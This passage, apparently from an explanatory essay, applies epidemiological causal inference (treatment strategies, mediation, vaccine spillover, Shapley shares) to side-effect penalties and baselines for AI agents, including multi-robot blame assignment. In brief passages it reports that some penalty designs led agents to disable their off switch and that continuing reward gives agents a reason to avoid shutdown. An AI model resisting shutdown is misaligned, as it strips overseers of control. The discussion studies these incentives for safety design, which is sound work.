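Hernán and Robins use the example of a five-year study of people with HIV, who may or may not take antiretroviral drugs each month. In such a study, "the effect of treatment" could mean either the effect of taking the drugs in one particular month or the effect of a treatment strategy, which is a rule that determines treatment in every month.

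"Always treat", "never treat" and "treat every other month" are static strategies, because they fix the schedule in advance. A dynamic strategy responds to events. For example, a doctor could wait until the patient's CD4 cell count, a measure of immune health, is low and prescribe the drugs every month from then on. The best strategy for a drug is almost always dynamic, since doctors have to stop prescribing it if it becomes toxic. Even with only static strategies, choosing whether to treat each month for 60 months gives over a quintillion schedules, and every pair of strategies defines an effect.

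The inaction baseline is the outcome of "never treat", a static strategy because the imagined agent takes the no-op whatever happens. The stepwise baseline is the outcome of a different strategy at each step, "do what the agent has done so far, but skip this dose". An inaction rollout adds "and take no more doses after that" to both sides of the comparison.

According to Hernán and Robins, if treating and not treating are both well defined in every month, then so is every strategy that combines them. So once the designer has defined the no-op, both baselines are also well defined. But they are used to answer different questions, and the answers can even be opposite.

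Suppose a sedative causes dependence. A patient who has taken it for years has a health score of 70 with today's dose and would fall to 50 without it. If the patient had never taken the drug, the score would be 80. Today's dose therefore raises the score by 20, while the whole course of treatment has lowered it by 10. A doctor needs the first figure to decide whether this patient should skip a dose, and the second to decide whether to start someone else on the drug.

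The stepwise baseline stops agents from offsetting, but only because it measures the effect of the latest action instead of the whole run. It therefore measures something different from the inaction baseline, though it can look like a corrected version of it.

### Earlier doses change later ones

Within a strategy, earlier treatments also affect later ones. In the HIV study, taking the drugs this month raises next month's CD4 count, and doctors use that count to decide whether to prescribe the drugs again. Hernán and Robins call this treatment-confounder feedback. A confounder is linked to both the treatment and the outcome and can make them look causally related when they are not.

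They illustrate the problem with an imaginary two-month trial of 32,000 people, in which the drugs have no effect on the final health score. A coin toss decides who gets the drugs in the first month. In the second month, people with a low CD4 count get them with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.4. People who took the drugs in both months average a score of 54.7, and people who never took them average 68, so the drugs seem to do harm.

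Comparing only people with the same CD4 count in the second month doesn't solve the problem. The people who took the drugs in both months still score 8 points lower, whether their counts are high or low, because the first month's drugs changed who has which count. Somebody whose count is low despite the drugs probably has worse immune damage than somebody whose count is low without them.

The correct method is to follow each strategy forward from the start. If everyone took the drugs in the first month, half would have a high count in the second month, and the average final score under "always treat" would be 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. If nobody took them, only a quarter would have a high count, and the average under "never treat" would also be 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60.

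The inaction baseline requires the same method. The designer has to run the world forward from the beginning without the agent's actions. The designer can't just imagine the agent idle in its present surroundings, because its earlier actions helped produce them.

### Adding up single doses

The two comparisons nevertheless have an exact relationship. Hernán and Robins describe a family of statistical models built from what they call "a last blip of treatment". For each month, the model compares taking that month's dose and then stopping for good with stopping immediately, given the same patient history up to that point. This is almost exactly the stepwise comparison with an inaction rollout.

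With two doses, where 1 means taking a dose and 0 means skipping it, the blips add up to the effect of the whole course:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

If we treat all earlier years of sedatives as the first dose and today's dose as the second, this becomes −10 = 20 − 30. Subtracting every blip from a patient's actual outcome gives the outcome the patient would have had without any treatment.

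A side-effect penalty usually breaks this equation because it ignores the signs. If all changes count, the deviation from the inaction baseline is 10, but the stepwise penalties add up to 20 + 30 = 50. If only losses count, the figures are 10 and 30. As long as the deviation is a difference in a single number and the rollouts run to the end, the stepwise total is at least as large as the final deviation from the inaction baseline, because scoring each step separately prevents gains at one step from cancelling losses at another.

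### The open door

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues has an example in which this matters. An agent has to go to the store, so it opens the front door of the house and steps outside. The wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door before going on.

Let the deviation be the difference in the number of broken vases, and let the weight β be 1. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for opening the door, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing after opening it, but not if the agent had stayed inside.

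If the agent walks on at the next step and leaves the door open, the vase breaks, but the agent receives no penalty because the vase would also have broken if it had stood still outside. If the agent closes the door, the vase survives when inaction would have broken it. This adds no penalty if only losses count, but adds another 1 if all changes count.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact. An agent that reaches the store has a deviation of 1 if it left the door open and 0 if it closed the door.

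| What the agent does | Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | Stepwise with rollouts, all changes | Inaction, on arrival at the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Opens the door and closes it | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |

Adding rollouts to the inaction baseline would not change which behavior gets the lower penalty. The agent would get a penalty of 1 for opening the door in either case and another 1 for leaving it open, so the total would be 2 if the agent left the door open and 1 if it closed the door.

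The stepwise penalty never favors closing the door. If only losses count, closing the door and leaving it open have equal penalties, and the agent will leave it open because closing it takes an extra step. If all changes count, closing the door also adds to the penalty. The same problem arises in any cleanup. The no-op always has a stepwise penalty of zero, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop damage it has set in motion, however great.

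Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), describes this as a trade-off in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Flo, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, writes that penalizing delayed effects is always desirable, but that an agent with the stepwise baseline has no incentive to offset an unwanted delayed effect once it has begun.

Keeping the signs would fix the door example, because the agent would earn back the 1 point it lost by opening the door when it closed it. But the agent would then gain reward for preventing any loss, including losses it would not have caused. In the sushi restaurant, it could earn reward by taking the dish away before the diner ate it, so it would again have an incentive to interfere.

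Lindner and colleagues criticize the rollout itself. It is computed as if the agent will never act again, so an agent that jumps is penalized for a fall even if it was going to land safely. They suggest simulating what the agent would really do next. In the door example, an agent that was going to close the door would then get no penalty for opening it. If only losses count, it would get no penalty for closing it either, for a total of 0, while an agent that was going to leave the door open would still get a penalty of 1.

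However, this works only if the agent sticks to its plan. Once the door is open, there is no penalty for leaving it open, so an agent that reconsiders at every step will walk on without closing it. An accurate simulation of its behavior would predict this, and the penalty for opening the door would be 1 again.

### When offsetting is desirable

Closing the door is a form of offsetting, just like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. If all changes count, the deviations are the same in both cases, so the designer can't use their size to tell the cases apart. With the inaction baseline, the deviation is 1 if the agent leaves things as they are and 0 if it undoes what it did. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the totals are 1 and 2. The designer wants the agent to close the door but leave the vase off the belt, so each baseline gets one case right and the other wrong.

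Taking the direction of the deviation into account does help here. If the penalty counts only losses, the inaction baseline gets both cases right, because a broken vase is a loss and a rescued one is not. But sometimes the task itself requires a change that the measure counts as a loss. For example, if the measure counts a locked gate as a loss, an agent rewarded for locking a gate at dusk could unlock it afterwards to reduce the penalty. Counting only losses also led agents to disable their off switch in the earlier experiments.

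Krakovna and colleagues think the important question is whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the store, so letting in the wind is not part of the objective. Keeping the vase from breaking is, because that was the whole purpose of taking it off the belt. Lindner and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They consider offsetting desirable when it reverses something that was only a means to completing the task, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of having completed it.

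Lindner and colleagues trace undesirable offsetting to the task reward. Designers usually reward an agent for completing a task but not for the consequences, so the agent loses no reward by undoing them.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline, which allows all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to prevent the undesirable kind. The agent would earn reward for every step in which the task is complete, instead of just once. If a rescued vase counts as a deviation of 1 at every step and β is 1, any reward above 1 per step makes the agent leave the vase alone. They argue that this is fair to ask of the designer, who has to know the task anyway.

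One of Lindner and colleagues' three objections is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects. In the vase example, a reward of 5 per step would leave the agent better off even with almost 4 more units of damage at every step. The designer could lower the reward to just above 1, but would first have to work out how large a deviation the task's own consequences cause, which is harder for a real task than for one vase.

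Another objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step indefinitely is worth 100 now. Ending every run at a fixed time would limit this incentive but not remove it. Finally, many tasks are never complete, so the designer has no finished state to reward.

### Exempting what the goal causes

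Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. If the task is to reach a goal state, the task's consequences are the variables that the goal's arrows point to, which they call its causal children. A suitable baseline would prevent the agent from interfering with these variables and allow offsetting everywhere else.

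This gives the right answer in both examples. The vase survives because it is off the belt, so its survival is a consequence of the goal and the agent must leave the vase alone. The door is open before the agent reaches its goal of being at the store, and the vase would break because of the open door, so the agent may close the door.

But the answer can depend on how detailed the graph is. If the graph includes the step "the vase does not fall", the vase's survival is a grandchild of the goal instead of a child. The exemption would therefore have to cover all the goal's descendants.

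Epidemiologists also separate the effects of a treatment by the routes they take. Hernán and Robins imagine a trial in which some smokers quit and others carry on smoking. Some of smoking's effect on heart attacks may run through high blood pressure, and the rest may take other routes. Let Y be whether a person has a heart attack, with 1 for smoking and 0 for quitting. Let M(0) be whether the person would have high blood pressure after quitting, and M(1) the same after carrying on. The total effect is the sum of two parts, each averaged over everyone in the trial:

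Pure direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Total indirect effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The first part is the effect smoking would have if it left each person's blood pressure as it would have been after quitting. The second is the extra effect of the change in blood pressure.

For an agent, let 1 be its actual run and 0 be inaction, and let M be whether the agent reaches its goal. Exempting the consequences of the goal then means penalizing only the direct effect. If Y is the number of broken vases, the examples give the following results.

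| What the agent does | Direct effect | Indirect effect, through the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the vase off the belt | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Goes to the store and leaves the door open | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Goes to the store and closes the door | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Once the agent has rescued the vase, there is no direct effect to offset. In the door case, the agent can avoid a direct effect of 1 by closing the door. Penalizing only direct effects therefore gives the agent the right incentive in both cases, even if all changes count.

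Y(1, M(0)) is difficult because it combines two different worlds. Hernán and Robins point out that no experiment on smoking and blood pressure could measure it, because nobody can keep smoking and also have the blood pressure they would have had if they had quit. A simulator could compute it by overwriting one variable, but the designer would have to specify what the overwritten world is like. The problem of versions arises again here, because an agent that sets off for the store without reaching it might find the store closed, or might turn back and come home through the open door.

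Hernán and Robins prefer to split the treatment itself. Cigarettes contain nicotine and other substances. Suppose nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances don't affect blood pressure. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for somebody who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial could include a third group who smoke them, and the results could show that these assumptions are wrong.

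Opening a door also has two effects, letting the agent out and the wind in. A revolving door would let the agent out while keeping out most of the wind. Comparing the two doors shows how much of the effect on the vase was unnecessary for the task, without having to imagine an agent that leaves for the store but never gets there.

A path-specific effect is more general still, because it counts only the changes that travel along chosen arrows in the graph. Farquhar and colleagues apply this idea to the agent's reward, so that the agent gains nothing from influencing the world along paths the designer has ruled out. In a penalty, it would let the designer exempt particular paths to a variable instead of the whole variable. Suppose the kitchen floor gets wet both because the shopping drips on it and because rain blows in through the open door. The wet floor is partly a consequence of reaching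 the store, but exempting it entirely would also excuse the rain. The designer could instead exempt only the path through the shopping, so that the penalty still counts the water from the rain.

### A task that never finishes

Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend their proposal to tasks where the agent earns reward gradually. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for every hour a greenhouse is at the right temperature. On a hot morning, it opens a vent. The right temperature makes the seedlings grow, which the owner wants, but it also encourages mold on a wall. If the vent stays open overnight, the wind will knock over some pots. The robot should close the vent in the evening, but it should not pull up the seedlings at the end of the season to make the greenhouse look as if the robot had never been there.

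Treating the last hour as the goal doesn't work, because the seedlings did most of their growing before then. Their growth would not be a consequence of the goal, so the robot would be free to pull them up. Treating every rewarded hour as a goal exempts too much. The temperature at ten o'clock is one reason the robot leaves the vent open at eleven, so the open vent would count as a consequence of the task, and the robot would have to leave it alone.

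The temperature plays the same role here as the CD4 count in the HIV study, because earlier actions affect it and it affects later ones. Hernán and Robins can draw such a loop without circular arrows by giving each month its own place in the diagram. The designer could do this for each hour, but the same vent would then be a means to the reward in one hour and a consequence of the reward in another.

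A path-specific rule does better because it could exempt the temperature's effects, except those that come through the robot's own later actions. The seedlings' growth would be exempt, but the vent and the broken pots would not. Unfortunately, the mold would be exempt too, since it also comes from the temperature. The graph shows which effects come from doing the task, but the owner still has to say which of them are welcome. The same is true of tasks with a clear goal state, although this is easy to overlook when the example is a single rescued vase.

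### A control condition with a history

The stepwise baseline avoids these difficulties by taking everything the agent has already done as given. In the earlier notation, it is Y(a₀, …, aₜ₋₂, no-op), where every action except the last is the agent's own. The agent's past actions therefore help determine what its next action is compared with. For example, doing nothing would have left the vase intact before the agent opened the door, but would break it one step later.

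The same thing can happen slowly. Suppose an agent takes over an office's invoices, and after a year the clerks who used to pay them have moved to other work. If the agent had never started, the clerks would still be paying the invoices, but if it skips a day now, nobody will pay them. Measuring against a skipped action can therefore weaken the penalty, because earlier actions that make inaction more harmful also make later actions look less harmful by comparison.

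In medicine, a patient's past doses also affect what happens when the patient stops, so Hernán and Robins let the effect of each blip depend on the patient's history. But an agent trained under a penalty may learn to exploit this dependence. Farquhar and colleagues' rule is that the default outcome must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action. The inaction baseline satisfies this rule for all of the agent's actions, but the stepwise baseline satisfies it only for the latest one.

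Yet Turner and colleagues wanted the baseline to account for how people respond to the agent. If the clerks are happier in their new jobs and the office has reorganized around the agent, the inaction baseline counts all of this as a deviation, including the changes the clerks chose. The stepwise baseline starts from the office as it is now, including any damage the agent has already done.

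## When one agent's action changes the effect of another's

In the invoice example, the harm from a day of inaction depended on what the clerks were doing by then. Epidemiologists encounter the same kind of dependence when they study vaccines.

A vaccine protects the person who gets it and makes them less likely to infect others. Someone's risk without the vaccine, Y(0), may therefore be high in a town where nobody else is vaccinated and close to zero in a town where nearly everybody is. Y(0) has no single value until we specify who else is vaccinated. This dependence, called spillover, violates Rubin's assumption even if the treatment has no hidden versions. Researchers handle it much as VanderWeele and Hernan handle versions of a treatment, by including other people's vaccination status in the definition of the potential outcome.

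### Four effects of one vaccine

The biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four vaccine effects in 2008, which Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, restate. Let Ȳ(a; α) be the average risk of infection for people with vaccination status a (1 for vaccinated, 0 for unvaccinated) in a group where a proportion α have had the vaccine. Let Ȳ(α) be the average risk for the whole group. If α′ is a higher proportion than α, the effects are:

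Direct effect: Ȳ(0; α′) − Ȳ(1; α′)

Indirect effect: Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′)

Total effect: Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′)

Overall effect: Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(α′)

The direct effect compares unvaccinated and vaccinated people in the same group. The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in two groups. The total effect is the sum of these two, and the overall effect compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

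As an invented example, take three towns of 1,000 people.

| Town | Vaccinated | Risk if unvaccinated | Risk if vaccinated | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 40% | – | 400 |
| B | 500 | 20% | 5% | 100 + 25 = 125 |
| C | 900 | 2% | 1% | 2 + 9 = 11 |

When town B is compared with town A, the direct effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40 − 20 = 20. The total effect is 35, and the overall effect is 40 − 12.5 = 27.5. This equals 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 20, because half of town B gets the total effect and the other half gets only the indirect one.

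In town C the direct effect is just 1 point, so anyone there who takes their neighbors' vaccination as given will conclude that their own hardly matters. All 900 vaccinated people could reason this way, even though town C has 389 fewer infections than town A.

Studies of COVID-19 vaccination often add up individual effects by multiplying the direct effect by the number of vaccinated people, then treat the total as the least that the vaccine could have achieved. In town B, where vaccination prevented 275 infections, this method gives only 500 × 0.15 = 75. In town C, it gives 9. But Jia and colleagues found in simulated epidemics that the method can also overestimate the benefit, for example if the disease spreads more easily or becomes deadlier over time. A likely reason is that vaccination delays some infections until the more dangerous period.

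The indirect effect above is the effect of other people's vaccination on an unvaccinated person. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, instead defines it as the effect of one unit's treatment on everyone else's outcomes, which is the kind of effect that side-effect penalties are about.

### Keeping the number of outcomes manageable

If a person's outcome could depend on everyone's treatment, each person in a group of 20 would have over a million potential outcomes. Researchers need some way to reduce that number.

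One way to handle interference is to assume that it is partial, meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes how a trial can then randomize twice, first choosing how to treat each group and then choosing which of its members to treat. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial of health advice in Honduras, assumed that advice could spread within a village but not between villages. It also assumed that the other households in a village affect a household's outcome only through the proportion of them that received the advice.

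That second assumption is an example of an exposure mapping. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) defines an exposure mapping as a function that converts the full list of treatments into the exposure each person receives, such as how many of their friends took part in a program. The mapping is correct if any two lists that give a person the same exposure also give them the same outcome. Hernán and Taubman applied the same test to ways of losing weight, and here it applies to ways of treating other people. If the mapping is correct, a form of Rubin's assumption holds again, with exposures in place of treatments.

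Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, show how much each assumption reduces the number of potential outcomes. Someone with ten neighbors who could affect them has 2¹¹ = 2,048 potential outcomes. If only the number of treated neighbors matters, there are 22, and if it only matters whether any neighbor is treated, there are four. Researchers usually have to assume how neighbors' treatments matter (the exposure mapping), though *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) proposes learning it from data with a neural network.

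The designer of a warehouse with 50 robots faces the same choices. Robots in different buildings probably don't affect each other's side effects, and side effects in a narrow corridor may depend only on how many robots are there, not which ones.

### Two agents and one tank

The people who receive a vaccine are also the ones who might fall ill, but an agent's actions often harm something other than the agent, such as a room or a water supply. *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference* (2018) deals with studies of the second kind, in which researchers treat one set of units and measure outcomes in another.

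Suppose two agents can each draw water from a shared tank, and there is a loss of 10 if the tank fails. Let L(z₁, z₂) be the loss, where zᵢ is 1 if agent i draws and 0 if it takes the no-op. The designer penalizes each agent for the loss relative to its own no-op, holding the other agent's action fixed. When both agents draw, agent 1's penalty is L(1, 1) − L(0, 1) and agent 2's is L(1, 1) − L(1, 0).

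| | The tank fails only if both draw | The tank fails if either draws |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pays | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Agent 2 pays | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Total from separate baselines | 20 | 0 |
| Joint baseline, L(1, 1) − L(0, 0) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The joint baseline is the world in which neither agent draws. It gives the actual loss in both cases.

One of the models that Karwa and colleagues discuss shows where the separate baselines go wrong. If there is no loss when nobody draws, we can write

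L(z₁, z₂) = b·z₁ + c·z₂ + θ·z₁·z₂

where b and c are the losses from each agent drawing alone and θ is the extra loss, positive or negative, when both draw. If the tank fails only when both draw, b and c are 0 and θ is 10. If either draw is enough, b and c are 10 and θ is −10. The joint loss is b + c + θ, but the separate payments add up to b + c + 2θ, because each agent pays for the interaction in full. When θ is 0, the totals agree and the designer can safely penalize the agents separately.

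Researchers who study responsibility have run into the same problem. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts an agent as responsible for an outcome if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it. By this definition, both agents are responsible if the tank fails only when both draw, and neither is responsible if either draw is enough. The definition can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real accident in which a driver braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision at that point. The car's driver could have prevented it by driving on, so under the definition he alone is responsible.

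### Do the totals matter?

A wrong total does harm only if it leads the agents to behave badly. Suppose each draw is worth 6, and the tank fails, for a loss of 10, only if both agents draw. It is best for only one agent to draw, since one draw is worth 6 and two are worth 12 − 10 = 2. With separate baselines, an agent that draws alongside the other gets 6 − 10 = −4, so one of them will stop. If the agents split the loss equally, each gets 6 − 5 = 1 and both keep drawing. The separate penalties total 20, which overstates the loss, but they produce the right behavior because they penalize each agent for the full loss it could prevent by stopping.

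Now suppose that one draw is enough to break the tank and each draw is worth 3. Two draws are worth 6 − 10 = −4, so neither agent should draw. But with separate baselines, neither agent is penalized as long as the other keeps drawing, so neither has a reason to stop. Similarly, each resident of town C could skip the vaccine at little risk if everyone else had it. If the agents that draw must split the joint loss, each gets 3 − 5 = −2 and is better off stopping. An agent left drawing alone would then bear the full loss of 10, so it would stop too.

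Penalizing each agent that draws by the full joint loss would give the right behavior in both examples. But this rule would be too strict if one draw were enough to break the tank and each draw were worth 6. Both agents should then draw, since together they gain 12 − 10 = 2, but neither would, because each would score 6 − 10 = −4 by drawing.

### What a joint baseline requires

The designer of a joint baseline must decide which agents it covers. This is simple if one company runs all the agents, but harder if two companies' delivery robots share a pavement and neither company can see the other's plans.

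Someone also has to predict what would happen if none of the agents acted. Studies with spillover often use this scenario as their reference point. For example, *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) measures effects against a benchmark with no treated units, because spillover generally rules out a comparison with a world in which only one unit goes untreated. But data from a world with no treatment are scarce. A fleet of working robots, for instance, may never all be idle at once. If a coin toss decides whether each of ten neighbors gets a treatment, the chance that none of them does is 1 in 1,024. Karwa and colleagues prove that, under ordinary randomization, the sample needed to estimate an effect against a fixed condition like this can grow exponentially with the number of neighbors.

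Researchers need much less data if they average over whatever the neighbors usually do. Suppose the other agent draws from the tank with probability q. The average penalty for drawing is 10q if the tank fails only when both agents draw, and 10(1 − q) if either draw is enough. When q is one half, each agent's penalty is 5 in both cases, and the two penalties add up to the joint loss. But if the agents nearly always draw, q is close to 1 and each agent's penalty returns to roughly 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

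The outcome under a joint baseline can also be disastrous. Suppose ten robots keep a cold store running and any nine of them could manage. If one robot stands idle, the food stays fresh, but if all ten do, it spoils. If the penalty counts only losses relative to the joint baseline, a robot that dropped a crate of food would not be penalized, because the food would have spoiled anyway. The same problem arises with the single driver on the winding road.

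### Dividing the joint loss

If the agents act one after another, the order can determine who is penalized. Each agent's penalty is the difference that its own action makes, given what earlier agents did and assuming that nobody acts later. The penalties always add up to the joint loss, just as the blips of a drug add up to the effect of the whole course. The second agent to draw receives the full penalty of 10 if the tank fails only when both draw, and the first receives it if either draw is enough. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a similar example of two factories whose pollution is unacceptable only if both pollute, and note that acting in sequence changes the situation.

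If the agents act at the same time, or if their order is accidental, the designer can average each agent's penalty over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint gain or loss. Each agent at the tank gets a penalty of 5 in both cases.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. Neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. If both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the reduction in crash probability to divide between them is 0.88.

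| Order | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Car 2 first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. If each car's share were instead the difference its braking would have made if the other had driven on, the shares would be 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to more than the whole crash.

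To calculate one car's share of responsibility, Mu and Najib assume that any car not yet in the order does whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking. If the baseline were inaction instead, neither car would bear any responsibility, because a car doesn't brake when nobody touches the controls. Mu and Najib also show how to compute stable combinations of strategies for agents that weigh their reward against their share of responsibility.

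### Tests on teams of robots

Two research groups have tested penalties for side effects that arise only when several agents act together. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, do not divide the penalty among the agents. In one simulation, robots push boxes across floors that become noisy when neighboring robots push at the same time, and the penalty for the noise is 10. In another, painting robots cause congestion when more than one enters a corridor, and the penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. Small groups of robots learn the value of their joint actions and choose those actions together. Each robot may give up some task performance, up to a set limit, to reduce side effects.

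With six robots pushing boxes, coordination removed 60% of the side effects. Robots that learned separately, each receiving an equal share of the penalty, removed about 50%. In a related test with six robots, the coordinated ones used on average 2.6% of the task performance they were allowed to sacrifice, and the separate ones used 9.5%. With seven robots in a larger space, coordination removed 90% of the side effects but used 36% of the allowance. Coordination also did better than a version in which an all-knowing program set a separate penalty for each robot. Since the loss from a shared noise or blockage depends on the combination of actions, it makes sense that choosing the actions together works better than dividing the penalty among the robots.

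The method relies on correct knowledge of which robots can affect each other and on error-free human feedback, both of which may be hard to get outside a simulation. Choudhury and colleagues gave the robots that knowledge in advance and simulated the feedback from which the program learned the penalties.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, do divide the penalty. A central program calculates the joint penalty R and gives each agent i a score

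bᵢ = ½ · [R* + ε + (R − Rᵢ)]

where R* is the largest joint penalty possible and ε is a tiny constant. Rᵢ is the lowest joint penalty that agent i could have achieved by changing only relevant things under its own control, such as the size of the shelf it is carrying. The agent then pays R · bᵢ / Σb, its share of the joint penalty. Like Mu and Najib, Rustagi and Saisubramanian compare each agent with its best alternative instead of with inaction.

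At the tank, each agent scores ½ · (10 + 10) = 10 if the tank fails only when both draw, and ½ · (10 + 0) = 5 if either draw is enough. The two agents' scores are equal in both cases, so each receives a penalty of 5. The rule is less fair to bystanders. A third agent that never went near the tank scores 5, because the formula adds R* to everyone's score to keep the numbers positive. With this agent included, the penalties are 4, 4 and 2 if the tank fails only when both draw, and equal for all three if either draw is enough. The Shapley value would give the bystander no penalty, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider it too slow to compute for hundreds of agents.

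They tested the method in simulations of robots that carry chemicals past coral, cook near garbage bins in a kitchen, and move large shelves through narrow warehouse corridors. The penalty grows more slowly as more robots join in, since an eleventh robot hardly makes a blocked corridor worse. If the penalty for N robots is log(N + 1), ten robots incur about 2.4, but removing any one of them saves only about 0.1. Separate baselines, which compare each robot's action with its absence while the other nine carry on, would account for only about 1.0 of the 2.4 in total. In all three settings, the method reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives did, even when only half the robots changed their behavior. It took 12 minutes to compute for 100 robots in the warehouse and nearly three and a half hours in the kitchen.

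They also ran two real robots on a floor plan where some side effects were unavoidable.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward, which treats other agents as part of the environment | 46.8% |
| Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, extended to unfamiliar situations | 10.3% |

A difference reward normally compares the team's result with what it would have been without one of the agents, much like a separate baseline. The version in this test instead compares the current penalty with the highest one the agent could have caused, so its poor result is weak evidence about the usual version.

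*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still compares a team with and without one member. Its agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and each is rewarded for the coverage that would be lost if it were removed. Two agents at the same landmark earn nothing for covering it, because it would stay covered if either one were removed. This works well for a reward, since it encourages one of them to go elsewhere, but the same calculation used as a penalty would penalize neither agent at the tank. The paper handles collisions through a separate constraint. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales penalties by a responsibility score and derives the smallest penalty that keeps harm within a chosen limit.

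### People who respond to the agent

A designer can make two robots share a penalty, but can't make a robot share one with a human cook. The baseline should still account for what the cook would do, because people respond both to what an agent does and to what it fails to do.

Let P(a) be what people would do if the agent took action a. The actual outcome is Y(a, P(a)), and the outcome of inaction is Y(no-op, P(no-op)). A baseline that holds other people's behavior fixed is Y(no-op, P(a)), the outcome if the agent did nothing and nobody noticed.

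For example, a cook sees a robot heading for the stove and leaves the kitchen, expecting it to watch a pot. The robot fetches a plate instead, and the pot boils over. If the baseline has the robot do nothing but keeps the cook's behavior fixed, the pot still boils over, so the robot receives no penalty. But if the robot had stayed in its corner, the cook would have turned off the stove. A baseline that includes this response penalizes the robot for the mess.

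Aronow and Samii point out that an exposure mapping doesn't distinguish effects that reach a person directly from those that come through changes in other people's behavior. A baseline doesn't need to separate them either, if the designer's model predicts both.

Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to allow for other agents' responses. It takes past responses as given, but whether it also allows for future ones depends on the rollout.

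A rollout helps account for how people respond to inaction. People may not notice that a robot has skipped one step, but they may intervene after it has stood idle for several. A long enough rollout includes the cook coming back to turn off the stove, provided the model of the cook is accurate.

When others respond to the agent's action, the rollout works against the aim. Suppose a robot moves a shelf and a worker then rearranges some tools around it. If the worker responds within the nine steps of Turner and colleagues' rollouts, the tools move in the simulated future after the robot's action but not in the one after the no-op, so the response can add to the robot's penalty. If the worker takes 20 steps, the robot is never penalized for the tools, because by the time they move, both simulated futures include the new arrangement. The baseline therefore penalizes quick responses but not slow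 ones. A rollout with no time limit, like the one Krakovna and colleagues use, would count both, though it would give slow responses less weight.

The experiments don't answer this question, because the person in the Damage environment paces back and forth whatever the agent does. A test would need simulated people who change their plans in response to the agent, and a designer who had decided which changes are welcome. The penalty is the same whether the worker moves the tools because the new layout is better or because the shelf now blocks the workbench.

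## Predicting what would have happened without the agent

A designer can settle what the no-op is, how long it lasts and how people respond to it, and still be unable to find the baseline state. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. The basic rules are deterministic, so the starting grid determines every later one. But a designer who is even slightly unsure of the starting grid may have many very different candidate baselines. The baseline is still well defined by VanderWeele's definition, because that refers to the actual state of the universe and not to what anybody knows about it.

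### States where nobody has tried the no-op

Suppose a hospital gives a heart transplant to every patient in critical condition and to half of the others. Its records show how noncritical patients do without a transplant, but they include no untreated critical patients. Positivity fails for the critical group, and more records from the same hospital won't help. Researchers can at least detect the problem by counting the untreated patients in each group.

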